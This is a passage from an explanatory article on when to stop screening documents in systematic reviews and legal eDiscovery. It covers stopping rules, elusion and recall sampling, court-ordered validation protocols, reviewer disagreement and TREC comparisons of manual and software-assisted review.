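where s sets the width of the margin. Fletcher and Stevenson used 0.25. With a threshold of 75%, the first estimate must be at least 81.25% or at most 56.25%. After five studies, all five estimates must be at least 76.25% or at most 71.25%. If some estimates have fallen above the threshold and others below it, the rule never stops the review. It also ignores the size of the studies, so a single small one reporting 85% could end the search.

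The other rule, Confidence Boundary, accounts for uncertainty by stopping when the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. At a 75% threshold, an estimate of 82% with a margin of error of nine points would not be enough to stop, but the same estimate with a margin of six points would be.

Fletcher and Stevenson tested both rules on 135 outcomes from diagnostic reviews, with thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 10% for the false positive rate (the share of healthy people the test wrongly flags). The table compares the two rules with a version of the knee rule that stops at a ratio of 2.

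| Rule | Unread, sensitivity question | Same decision as all the evidence | Unread, false positive question | Same decision as all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 93.3% | 80.7% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Confidence Boundary | 74.1% | 92.6% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| Knee | 74.7% | 98.1% | 74.7% | 99.3% |

Confidence Boundary saved more reading than the knee rule on the false positive question but was less accurate. On the sensitivity question, it saved slightly less reading and was slightly less accurate, although it found only 42% of the relevant studies and the knee rule found 91%. Low recall doesn't necessarily mean less reading, because the last relevant studies may come soon after the others in a good ranking.

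Confidence Boundary's main advantage was in continuing when the evidence could not settle the question. Fletcher and Stevenson count stopping as appropriate if the confidence interval from all the studies clears the threshold, and continuing as appropriate if it doesn't. On sensitivity, Confidence Boundary's decisions were appropriate for 80% of outcomes, compared with 58.5% for the knee rule, which stopped early almost every time.

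The 92.6% agreement slightly overstates how reliable early stopping is. For 22% of the outcomes, Confidence Boundary never stopped early, so its decision was bound to match the one from all the evidence. Of the roughly 105 early stops, about 10 led to a different decision. The rule also checks a 95% interval after every study and stops the first time it clears the threshold, so each check is another opportunity for a chance result to end the review. Fletcher and Stevenson call both rules heuristics and warn that the rules may stop too early or too late when studies are few or their results are skewed.

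### Weighing the next document against its cost

A threshold rule treats all wrong decisions alike, but adopting a bad test may do more harm than rejecting a good one. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) assign a value to each result and have reviewers continue only while the next document is worth the cost of reading it.

For a medical test, their utility function has four values. B is the gain from adopting a good test, and L_g is the loss from rejecting it. G is the gain from rejecting a poor test, and L_r is the loss from adopting it. If b is the current probability that the test is good, the expected values of the two choices are:

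adopt: bB − (1 − b)L_r

reject: (1 − b)G − bL_g

The team would choose the larger. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing:

EVPI = min[b(B + L_g), (1 − b)(G + L_r)]

This is the chance that the team's current choice is wrong, multiplied by the difference between being right and being wrong. One more document can't be worth more than the truth itself, and it helps only if it contains usable evidence. If the probability of that is ρ and reading the document costs c, the team continues while

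ρ × EVPI > c

Suppose a right decision gains $2,500, a wrong one loses $2,500, and reading a document costs $1. If the team is 90% sure that the test is good, perfect information is worth 0.1 × $5,000, or $500. The team should read the next document if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of containing usable evidence. If the team is 99% sure, perfect information is worth $50, and the chance must exceed 1 in 50.

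These amounts are in the same proportions as those in the balanced version of Fletcher and Stevenson's experiment, which used 68 outcomes from diagnostic reviews. The table converts their results into the same dollars. Their batch rule applies the calculation to a group of documents at a time, because a single study rarely changes a pooled estimate much.

| Rule | Documents read | Right decisions | Net value per decision |
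|---|---|---|---|
| Batch rule | 621 | 88.2% | $1,290 |
| Read the first 100 documents | 100 | 75.0% | $1,150 |
| Knee detection | 1,586 | 98.5% | $840 |
| Machine-learned rule aimed at recall | 6,012 | 100% | −$3,510 |

A fixed budget of 100 documents worked better than the batch rule when the user was willing to adopt a test on weak evidence. The reduction in reading was largest in a separate experiment on patents, where one earlier document describing the same invention is enough to defeat an application. The cautious version of the simplest rule stopped the review after an average of 3.4 documents per application, which found 8% of the relevant ones and led to the right decision 89% of the time. QBCB, the certification rule based on a hidden sample, led to the right decision every time but required reading 2,148 documents.

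Fletcher and Stevenson argue that scoring by net value doesn't guarantee a win for a rule designed to maximise it, because the rule acts on uncertain estimates while the scoring uses the true labels. That answers the charge of circularity, but the result still depends on the assumed prices. If reading a document costs $1, their medical experiment assumes that a wrong decision about a diagnostic test loses only $2,500. If a right decision gained more than about $23,000 and a wrong one lost as much, the rule that read 6,012 documents would have beaten the batch rule's stopping points. The batch rule would also read further at those stakes, so the method may still be sound, but a hospital shouldn't expect the same savings.

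The method also needs data from finished reviews to estimate how likely each document is to be useful. Fletcher and Stevenson tested it only on fixed rankings, not on rankings that software updates as people read.

### Facts instead of documents

In a lawsuit, the equivalent of a stable estimate is a production that already contains every important fact. Roitblat's *FOMO* (2021) estimates how often a search would miss such a fact. It builds on his EDRM article about 80% recall.

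Suppose a search with 80% recall has found 100,000 responsive documents and missed 25,000. In *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, Roitblat (2022) considers a fact just rare enough to have a 5% chance of being absent from the 100,000, which means about one responsive document in 33,000 contains it. Such a fact has a 53% chance of appearing among the missed documents, so the chance that the search has missed it and further work could find it is 2.6% (5% × 53%). Roitblat puts this chance at 4.75% for 50% recall and concludes that more searching is unlikely to uncover significant new information.

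That conclusion goes further than the calculation supports. The 2.6% applies to one fact that appears three or four times in the collection. If misses are random, a search with 80% recall has a 20% chance of missing a fact recorded in only one document. A lawsuit also involves many facts, and if 40 of them were as rare as Roitblat's example, the search would miss about one on average.

Roitblat's main test used nearly 12 million web pages in 64 categories. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times, and in 95% of the shuffles the first 18.4% of pages covered every category. But covering a broad category is much easier than finding the one email that proves who knew what. He replies that a highly probative document can count as a separate fact, and that nothing should make it systematically harder to find. The STAIRS case suggests otherwise, since people who were perhaps to blame avoided the word "accident".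 Roitblat also takes the satisfaction of the lawyers in that case as a sign that 20% recall met their needs, but they were satisfied because they believed they had 75%.

### When the missing studies are different

A stable estimate can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the large study in the 20-study example uses unusual terms, so the software ranks it last. If the small studies all report a sensitivity close to 80%, the pooled estimate hardly changes as the team finds them. If the team treats the patients as one sample, the 95% confidence interval lies above 75% after only three studies. A team using Confidence Boundary would stop there and adopt a test that it would have rejected with all 20 studies.

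Norman and colleagues tested for this bias by repeating their simulations with the citations in random order. Once the same number of relevant studies had been found, the errors were about the same as with the ranked list, so the software did not seem to rank studies with particular results higher. They expect their findings on stable estimates to hold for any similarly unbiased ranking. However, they could use only studies listed in PubMed, the main free database of medical research, and they cite earlier work showing that studies found in another database but not in PubMed report consistently smaller effects.

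Other tests of ranking software give mixed results on whether it favours some kinds of document over others. Singh, Thomas and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews*, found that a basic version of active learning favours documents similar to one another. In *Assessing Expert System-Assisted Literature Reviews With a Case Study* (2019), a screening tool found 239 relevant papers and missed 39. The missed papers were distributed across subject categories quite differently from those it found, although the overall picture stayed much the same. However, Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, report high recall for each aspect of a topic in their simulations.

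*Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) describes 30 runs in which more than 90% of the misses came from the same tenth of the relevant studies. The tool never missed a paper that the original reviewers had discussed at length, so the missed studies mattered little in that case. But when a tool repeatedly misses the same studies, the ones it finds are far from a random sample, and in another review the missed studies could be the ones that disagree with the rest.

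Few researchers have checked whether missed studies change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (2023) identifies only two earlier attempts, both involving reviews in which one person, rather than two, screened each citation. One found no change, and the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

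Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof about selected documents applies here too. A running estimate uses only the studies already found, so even a steady estimate doesn't limit what the unread studies might report. Norman and colleagues could check for bias because people had already screened every citation in their 48 reviews. A team that wants similar evidence about a new review has to read a random sample of the unread citations.

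## What a sample of the discarded documents can show

In what lawyers call an elusion test, someone draws documents at random from the discard pile at the end of a review, reads them and reports the share that is relevant, known as elusion. The test is fairly cheap, and the result is easy to state in a letter to the other side. Lawyers disagree about what a good result proves. Some protocols set a ceiling on elusion, as though low elusion showed that the review had found most of the relevant documents. Others use the result only as one of the figures needed to calculate recall.

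### How a review that finds nothing can pass

In the collection of 1,000,000 documents used earlier, 20,000 are relevant. Suppose the review software discards the whole collection. Recall is zero, but elusion is 20,000 out of 1,000,000, or 2%, so the review passes under a 3% ceiling. A random sample of 2,400 discarded documents would contain about 48 relevant ones, and the ceiling allows 72, so the sample would exceed the ceiling less than once in a thousand tries.

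A review that selects nothing has an elusion equal to the prevalence of the collection, so it would pass any elusion ceiling set above the prevalence. A ceiling can also fail a good review when prevalence is high. Suppose 400,000 of the million documents were relevant, and a review selected 400,000 documents, of which 360,000 were relevant. Recall and precision would both be 90%, but the 600,000 discarded documents would include 40,000 relevant ones. Elusion would be 6.7%, and the review would fail any ceiling lower than that.

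The 3% ceiling comes from *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright class action in which authors accuse a maker of AI chips of training language models on pirated books. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* describes the protocol, which Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved in July 2026. A party that uses AI to decide which documents are responsive must sample the ones the AI excludes, at a 95% confidence level and a two-percentage-point margin of error. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the protocol's requirement that elusion "shall not exceed 3%".

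The protocol's ceiling on elusion is strict only if relevant documents are common. Elusion in Landow's sample was about 2.9%, and recall was 81% because about 13% of the documents were relevant. In the million-document collection, an elusion of 2.9% would mean that the software had done worse than choosing at random. Twigger, a lawyer who reviewed the protocol on her podcast, calls the ceiling "pretty aggressive" in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* and places the agreement at the demanding end of what lawyers have required of TAR. That is a fair description of the paperwork, since the parties must disclose every prompt and report any change to one within three business days.

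According to Twigger, the Cerebras parties must report prevalence, recall and precision in addition to meeting the 3% ceiling on elusion, and must confer and correct the process if they exceed it. Those figures let an opponent judge whether a low elusion rate is good evidence that the review found most of the relevant documents. Other lawyers may copy the ceiling because it is short and leave out the other requirements.

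### Where the figure of 2,400 comes from

Many protocols call for a sample of about 2,400 documents. The number follows from the usual formula for the margin of error on a percentage. If a share p of the discard pile is relevant and someone reads n documents at random, then at 95% confidence

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

or, rearranged,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

Nobody knows p in advance, so lawyers use the value that gives the largest sample, which is 0.5. For a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0004, or 2,401. A margin of five points needs only 385 documents. The size of the pile hardly affects n unless the pile is small.

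Parties may also dispute the choice of margin. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), another copyright case brought by authors, the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two points, which implies a sample of about 3,400 documents. OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of five points, which implies about 385. The law firm Sidley reports that the parties also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. Illman, who also handled that case, ordered each party to disclose how it validated its searches and how it chose its confidence level, but didn't impose either side's numbers.

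A margin of two percentage points in a pile of 950,000 is 19,000 documents, nearly as many as all the relevant documents in the example. The formula assumes the worst case, in which half the pile is relevant. When elusion is low, a sample of 2,400 documents gives a much narrower range, which is more useful when expressed as the number of missed documents it allows.

Suppose the sample contains no relevant documents at all. If the true elusion rate is e, the chance of drawing 2,400 irrelevant documents in a row is

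(1 − e)²⁴⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when e is about 0.125%. The reviewers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.125% of the discard pile is relevant. In a pile of 950,000, that still allows about 1,190 missed documents.

Whether 1,190 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant ones the review found. If it found 16,000, recall is at least 16,000 ÷ 17,190, or about 93%. Suppose a second review, of a collection where relevant documents are much rarer, found only 200, and a sample of its discard pile gave the same upper limit of 1,190 missed. Recall is then guaranteed to be only at least 200 ÷ 1,390, or about 14%. True recall may be far higher, but the sample can't show it. To guarantee 80% recall, the second review would have to rule out 51 missed documents among the 950,000 discarded, which takes a sample of more than 50,000 with no relevant documents in it.

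### Turning elusion into a range for recall

e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015) sets out a simple way to report this uncertainty. Reviewers work out a low and a high estimate of the number of missed documents from the discard sample, then calculate recall twice:

lowest recall = found ÷ (found + highest estimate of missed)

highest recall = found ÷ (found + lowest estimate of missed)

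The number found counts only documents that someone has verified as relevant.

ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* applies the same reasoning to two reviews with identical elusion tests. In each review, the team discarded 100,000 documents, read a sample of 383 of them, and found five responsive. At 95% confidence, between 400 and 3,000 of the discarded documents (0.4% to 3%) are responsive. One review had found 30,000 responsive documents, so its recall was between 91% and 99%. The other had found only 4,000, so its recall was between 57% and 91%. An opposing party who would be satisfied with the first review would therefore have good reason to object to the second.

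The article recommends working backwards from the recall target instead of choosing a standard sample size. A team that has found 4,000 responsive documents and wants at least 75% recall can miss at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of a discard pile of 100,000. If it expects an elusion of about 0.65%, it needs to sample 1,078 discarded documents and find no more than seven responsive ones. In the article's example, the team finds three, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. Unlike setting a fixed margin of error on elusion, this method makes the team state its recall target before it draws the sample.

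Elusion testing saves less work than its supporters suggest when relevant documents are rare. One argument in e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) is that when only 1% of documents are responsive, reviewers have to work hard to collect enough of them to estimate recall directly, and can avoid that work by using elusion to estimate it indirectly. But to estimate 80% recall to within about five points in the million-document example, a team would need to sample roughly 12,300 documents from the whole collection, or 9,300 from the discard pile. Relevant documents are even rarer in the discard pile, so most of the documents sampled would still be irrelevant. The discard sample can be much smaller only if the team accepts a wide range for recall, or if its review has found so many relevant documents that the possible misses hardly affect recall.

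Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, part of the manual for its review software, recommends "Elusion with Recall" to users who aren't sure which test to choose. This test samples the whole collection and reports prevalence and recall as well as elusion. According to the manual, the prevalence estimate helps users interpret the elusion rate, and regulators often ask for recall.

### Sampling without a pass mark

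A court can order an elusion test without setting a maximum acceptable elusion rate. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) set a sample size but no such limit. After the producing party handed over the responsive documents found in the sample, the two sides had to discuss whether to change the search terms. If they couldn't agree, Judge Johnston would weigh the cost of more searching against its benefit, and might make the requesting party pay part of that cost.

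Johnston described the number of missed documents as a "known unknown" that a random sample would make known. A sample can estimate that number, within limits, but judging the search also requires the number of relevant documents it found. Setting only a ceiling on the share of discards that are responsive can lead to a mistake that appears in an article Johnston quoted to show that lawyers had sampled discards before TAR. The article defended a search because less than 5% of the sampled discards were potentially responsive, which meant that 95% had been "appropriately cast aside". By that measure, a search that found nothing in a collection with 2% prevalence would score 98%.

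Five years later, the same court had to deal with a very low elusion rate in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute. Favro recounts in *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that Deal Genius had to repeat part of its email search and produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

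The court had appointed a lawyer, Philip Favro, as special master to manage the dispute. By the time he ruled in July 2023, the discard pile had grown to 662,502 documents, and he estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. Even if the estimate of 530 was right, the resulting elusion of 0.08% was consistent with very different levels of recall. If Deal Genius had found only the 54 documents, recall would have been about 9%. But it had also produced well over 2,000 other documents late in the case, and if those were all relevant and belonged in the same calculation, recall would have been about 80%.

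O2COOL then proposed a search term that added two people's names. It matched 28 documents in the discard pile, and Deal Genius agreed that all 28 were relevant. Favro doubted the elusion test because its sample had included none of them. That criticism is too harsh, because each document had only about a 1 in 250 chance of selection, and a good sample would miss all 28 nearly nine times out of ten. Finding these 28 was also consistent with an estimate that several hundred relevant documents had been missed.

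He was right that the rate was misleading. Deal Genius had exported two people's complete mailboxes, including emails from outside the relevant years. Irrelevant emails in the discard pile lower the elusion rate without improving recall. If another 950,000 irrelevant documents were added to the discard pile in the million-document example, elusion would fall from 0.42% to 0.21%, but the review would still have missed the same 4,000 documents. Favro suggested that parties might stop searching once elusion falls below an agreed rate, such as 2%. He added that if the pile is large and relevant documents are rare, they should consider more search terms even when the rate is low.

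His solution also required much less reading than a larger sample. A second proposed term matched 18 documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails, and he ordered Deal Genius to review them. He would have thought it disproportionate to order a review of 660,000 documents to find some 530 relevant ones, but not a review of 50. A random sample is good for estimating how many relevant documents a search missed, but it is a poor way to find them. Deal Genius found only two relevant documents among the 2,397 it read at random, while all 28 of those chosen by name were relevant.

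### Three samples instead of one

A court in the same district had already approved a fuller test in January 2018, in an antitrust case against chicken producers. *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) required both sides to validate their reviews by sampling from all the documents that entered them. Maura Grossman, whose work with Gordon Cormack appears throughout this field, was the special master and signed the order under the judge's authority.

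Once a party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it divides the reviewed collection into three groups and draws a random sample from each:

- 500 documents from those marked responsive
- 500 from those that people read and marked non-responsive
- 2,000 from those that the TAR software excluded, so that nobody read them

If people read everything without TAR, the third group doesn't exist and the party draws 2,500 documents from the second group. The samples then go into a single set that doesn't show each document's group or earlier label. A lawyer who knows the case reads the set and decides which documents are responsive. The lawyer may have worked on the original review but must not see the earlier labels.

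Suppose the three groups contain 100,000, 200,000 and 700,000 documents, and the lawyer marks 450, 10 and 40 of the sampled documents as responsive.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Marked non-responsive by people | 200,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Excluded by software | 700,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 14,000 |

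Estimated recall is the number of responsive documents found, divided by the total in all three groups:

90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 4,000 + 14,000) = 83%

A party that tested only the unread pile would count all 100,000 documents in the first group as responsive, ignore the 4,000 that people wrongly rejected, and report 100,000 ÷ 114,000, or 88%. The formula in the order also gives a single figure with no margin of error. In this example, sampling error alone makes the range about 79% to 87%. Much of that error comes from small counts, since each responsive document in the second sample represents 400 documents, and each one in the third represents 350.

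Under Grossman's order, a recall of about 70% to 80%, measured in this way, is consistent with an adequate review. But a review may be adequate with lower recall or inadequate with higher recall, depending on what it missed. The producing party therefore has to give the other side a table of all 3,000 decisions and a copy of each responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that it had not already produced or set aside for production. In the worked example, that would be up to 50 documents, representing 18,000.

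Reading those 50 documents can show whether the review missed anything important, which the recall percentage doesn't measure. If nearly all of them are copies of emails already produced, another round of review would add little. If several concern a meeting that appears nowhere in the production, the review has a serious gap even at 83% recall. The parties then discuss whether the review is substantially complete, and the special master decides if they can't agree. If the discarded groups still contain many responsive documents that matter and aren't duplicates, the review continues and the party repeats the validation, though a repeated test gives a poor review another chance to pass by luck.

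The disclosed documents are much more likely to reveal large gaps than small ones. The third sample covers one document in 350. If the software wrongly excluded 1,000 documents about a particular meeting, the chance that at least one would appear in the sample is about 94%. If it excluded 100, the chance is about 25%, and for a single decisive email it is less than 0.3%. A party looking for one particular document would do better to search for names and dates, as O2COOL did.

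### How much the elusion test overstates recall

The value of the extra samples depends on how often people mislabel documents. In a hypothetical from ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a review of 5,000,000 documents appears to have 76% recall when the team samples only the unread pile, but 37% when it samples all three groups. The gap is so large because the example assumes that 40% of the documents people marked non-responsive were actually responsive.

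The article also reports measurements from real documents. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), O'Halloran, McManus, Harbison, Grossman and Cormack compared the two kinds of estimate on a review of 169,000 documents. In the results that ACEDS quotes, the elusion method gave recall estimates 16 to 36 percentage points higher. One estimate fell from 94% to 65% with the fuller samples, and another from 91% to 55%.

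In June 2026, Keeling, Mangum, Nelson and Reiss of the law firm Redgrave reported another gap of 36 points, in a regulatory matter where few documents were responsive. The TAR software reported 100% recall because a sample of its discard pile, the documents nobody had read, contained nothing responsive. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without seeing the earlier decisions, estimated recall at 64%. The software had shown responsive documents to contract reviewers who marked them non-responsive, and the discard-pile sample couldn't include those documents. The software may have ranked the documents well, but the process as a whole still missed about a third of the responsive ones.

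These comparisons come from people with a stake in the subject. Grossman and Cormack have a professional interest in the method that Grossman's order made well known, and the ACEDS article is by someone who has advised plaintiffs in cases where his side wanted fuller testing. The quoted results may also be the more striking ones, so they don't show how large the error usually is. The direction of the error is harder to dispute, because an elusion-only estimate counts every document marked responsive as correctly marked and leaves out every responsive document that reviewers rejected, and both raise the recall estimate.

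Judges have begun to accept the argument. ACEDS reports that the court handling the Uber passenger litigation rejected Uber's plan to test only the unread documents and ordered the same three samples as in *Broiler Chicken*. In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Singh ordered the *Broiler Chicken* method in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation. The judge was reluctant to make the defendant use its opponent's method, but feared that the defendant's elusion-only plan would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

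### Losses before the review begins

Even those three samples cover only the documents left after keyword searches and other culling, and Gilbert's order treats the adequacy of that collection as settled. A responsive document that contains none of the keywords isn't in any of the three groups, so it can't lower the recall estimate.

The recall rates of successive stages multiply. If culling keeps 80% of the responsive documents and the review then finds 85% of those, end-to-end recall is 68%. Each stage would meet a 75% target on its own, but the whole process would not.

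A team can measure the whole process by treating the culled documents as a fourth group. Suppose the million documents in the *Broiler Chicken* example were what remained of 4,000,000 after a keyword search. The team samples 2,000 of the 3,000,000 that the keywords removed and finds 18 responsive, an elusion of 0.9%. That small percentage stands for 27,000 documents, which is more than the review itself missed. End-to-end recall is

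90,000 ÷ (108,000 + 27,000) = 67%

instead of 83%. The estimate is also much less certain, because each of the 18 documents stands for 1,500. Sampling error in this group alone makes the range about 60% to 73%, so a team that culls heavily needs a larger sample of what it culled.

The samples in *City of Rockford* and *Broiler Chicken* cover different parts of this calculation. The *Rockford* sample came from documents that matched none of the search terms, so it could reveal responsive documents that the keywords had missed but not those that reviewers had rejected. The *Broiler* samples could reveal mistakes by the reviewers and the software, but not responsive documents that the keywords had missed. A party that took both kinds of sample would have nearly everything it needed for an end-to-end estimate.

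In *Tremblay*, Illman required the parties to disclose that estimate. Sidley reads his order to mean that the estimate covers the whole collection. If the parties disagreed, they had to discuss the tool and settings behind it, but Illman did not set a minimum or prescribe how to calculate it. The estimate is a stronger disclosure than an elusion rate, because a producing party can't improve it by missing relevant documents in the keyword search instead of in the review.

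The Cerebras protocol addresses the same problem in its rules on layering, which means applying two culling methods to one set of documents. Twigger explains that a party planning to do this must disclose it beforehand, compare hit counts with and without the extra layer, and let the other side sample the excluded documents. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) also separates the two stages, with one appendix for validating exclusions by search term or metadata, such as dates, and another for validating the review.

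End-to-end recall is still measured from a starting point, which in *Tremblay* is the collection. If nobody collected an employee's files, the relevant emails in them don't count as missed. Sampling can't find those emails, so an opponent has to learn about them another way, such as from witnesses or from copies held by the people the employee corresponded with.

### Who draws the sample and who reads it

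The producing party usually draws the sample, reads it and reports the result. An opponent has to trust that the draw was random and the reader was fair. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the plaintiffs couldn't even get the result. The Broiler order improves on the usual practice by requiring the expert to read blind and the producing party to disclose the missed documents, but the expert may still be that party's own lawyer. The other side sees the documents the expert marked responsive, but only a table row for each of the others.

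The antitrust division of the US Department of Justice keeps more control in its model agreement for using predictive coding to answer a Second Request, its demand for documents in a merger investigation. The company runs the software over everything it has collected from the agreed people, after removing duplicates. It may not first shrink the collection with search terms or email threading (grouping messages by conversation), so relevant documents can't be lost unnoticed in a keyword cull. Unless the division agrees in writing, the company also may not have people remove documents that the software has marked responsive, except to protect privileged information.

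After training and quality checks, the company generates five random samples of the non-responsive, non-privileged documents. The division chooses one or two of them and reads the documents itself. A company that wanted to hide missed responsive documents would have to remove them from all five samples, since it doesn't know which ones the division will choose. The reading generally takes less than a day, and the division promises to finish within three business days.

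The model agreement leaves the recall level, margin of error and confidence level blank, so it doesn't set a government standard for any of them. It requires both a recall figure and a separate sample of the non-responsive documents, but the division disclaims any view that the law requires such procedures. Few private litigants could obtain the same terms. A company that needs merger clearance has a strong reason to cooperate, while a defendant in a lawsuit may be content to wait for its opponent to prove a deficiency.

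The company removes privileged documents before handing over the samples, so the samples have to be large enough to remain statistically valid without them. After reading the samples, the division's lawyers meet the company to discuss the documents they consider responsive, including any that the company still believes it was right to discard.

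## Whose judgement of relevance is the yardstick

The Justice Department's lawyers and the company may disagree about which documents were relevant, even after reading the samples. Every recall estimate depends on someone's judgement of relevance. The statistical methods for sampling account for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but they assume that each document was labelled correctly.

### How often reviewers agree

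Two reviewers can agree on most documents because most are obviously irrelevant. Overlap, a stricter measure of agreement, is the number of documents that both reviewers mark relevant divided by the number that at least one marks relevant. If one reviewer picks four documents and another picks three, with two in common, they have picked five different documents between them and their overlap is 40%.

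*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) discusses two studies of overlap between reviewers' relevance judgements. Ellen Voorhees compared three independent sets of judgements by information retrieval experts, covering 13,435 documents and 49 TREC topics, and found that any two sets overlapped by 42% to 49%. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two professional teams relabel a random sample of 5,000 documents from a merger investigation involving Verizon and MCI. The two teams' judgements overlapped by 28%, and each team's overlap with the original production was about 16%.

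The two teams gave the same label to about 70% of the documents, mostly by marking them not relevant. They agreed on only about 580 of the roughly 2,070 documents that at least one team marked relevant.

A senior Verizon lawyer then settled the 1,487 disagreements. Grossman and Cormack scored the teams against his decisions, counting any label the teams had agreed on as correct. They also scored the teams against the original production.

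| Labels treated as correct | Team A recall | Team B recall | Team A precision | Team B precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed labels plus the senior lawyer's decisions | 77% | 84% | 61% | 56% |
| Original production | 49% | 53% | 20% | 18% |

The teams' work is the same in both rows. The first row overstates their recall, because a relevant document that both teams rejected counts as irrelevant. The second relies on a production that the Justice Department had accepted but nobody had shown to be correct. Two software-assisted reviews of the same documents had recall of 46% and 53% when scored against the production. Changing the labels therefore affected recall far more than switching from people to software did.

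### What relabelling does to a 75% figure

Suppose a review finds all 1,000 documents that the lawyer in charge considers relevant. A second lawyer independently labels the whole collection and also marks 1,000 documents relevant, 667 of which are the same. That is an overlap of 50%, since 667 is half of the 1,333 documents that at least one lawyer marked. The review's recall is 100% by the first lawyer's labels but only 67% by the second's.

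When both people mark the same number of documents, the first person's recall by the second person's labels is

recall = 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap)

The formula gives 66% for an overlap of 49%, the highest in Voorhees's study, and 44% for the Verizon teams' overlap of 28%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for a retrieval system, because people did not agree with one another more closely than that.

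The meaning of a 75% recall therefore depends on who labelled the validation sample. If the lawyer who trained the software also labelled the sample, about a quarter of the documents that lawyer wanted are missing. If an independent lawyer labelled it, 75% may be close to the highest score a careful review could get. The organisers of TREC's legal exercises similarly described the recall of several software-assisted teams as "about as high as might reasonably be measured" in their 2011 overview, as eDiscovery Daily Blog reports. A protocol that sets a recall target should also specify who will label the sample, because few reviews could reach a 95% target if the overlap between the reviewer's judgements and the checker's were only 50%.

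But a lawyer can't dismiss every missed document as a difference of opinion. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that a software-assisted team and a senior lawyer had both judged relevant. One request was about destroying records and the other about football. Grossman and Cormack classed 65% of the rejections as plain mistakes, 31% as misreadings of the request, and only 4% as open to debate. The plain mistakes included rejecting an email that asked a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues. In one misreading, reviewers rejected automatic warnings to delete emails from a full mailbox, which the senior lawyer counted as relevant to the destruction of records.

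They made these classifications themselves, and some cases are less clear than they suggest. One error they called "inarguable" involved a message whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 am, with no indication of what was being shredded. Still, if most of the missed documents were oversights, a second reading would recover many of them.

### People against software

The documents about shredding and football came from the 2009 TREC exercise, which is also the source of Landow's figures for manual review and predictive coding. The organisers used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and wrote seven mock requests for production. Each request had its own senior lawyer, who advised the competing teams and wrote guidelines for the human reviewers.

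To score the teams, law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal against labels they thought were wrong, and the senior lawyer decided the appeals. Grossman and Cormack then scored the reviewers' original labels against the corrected ones and estimated how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. They compared the results with those of two software-assisted teams, from the University of Waterloo and the legal search company H5, whose members read an average of 1.9% of the collection for each request.

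| Request | Software-assisted recall | Human recall | Software-assisted precision | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Accounting treatment | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of records | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

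The difference in average precision was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not. The recall difference came from the requests about forecasts and destroyed records. On the other three requests, the human reviewers averaged 78% recall and the software-assisted teams 74%. The exercise is good evidence that software can match people's recall with much less reading and far fewer false positives, but much weaker evidence that software finds more of the relevant documents.

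The choice of teams also limits how far the result generalises. Of the eleven teams that took part, Grossman and Cormack chose the two they thought most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on the entry from one of them, Waterloo. Their aim was to disprove the belief that manual review is always best, and two strong teams are enough for that. But lawyers can't assume that an ordinary TAR product will do as well.

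The scoring method is also open to objection. The human figures come from a first pass, so they don't measure how well the same reviewers would have done if someone had checked and corrected their work. Only the teams could appeal, and they had no reason to challenge a label that favoured them, so a wrong decision on an appeal would usually have helped a team. But Grossman and Cormack found that the teams had failed to appeal some reviewer errors, which made the reviewers look better than they were. They also point out that relevant documents were more common in the samples than in the full collection, where tired or bored reviewers might have missed more.

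### How a 1% error rate distorts an elusion test

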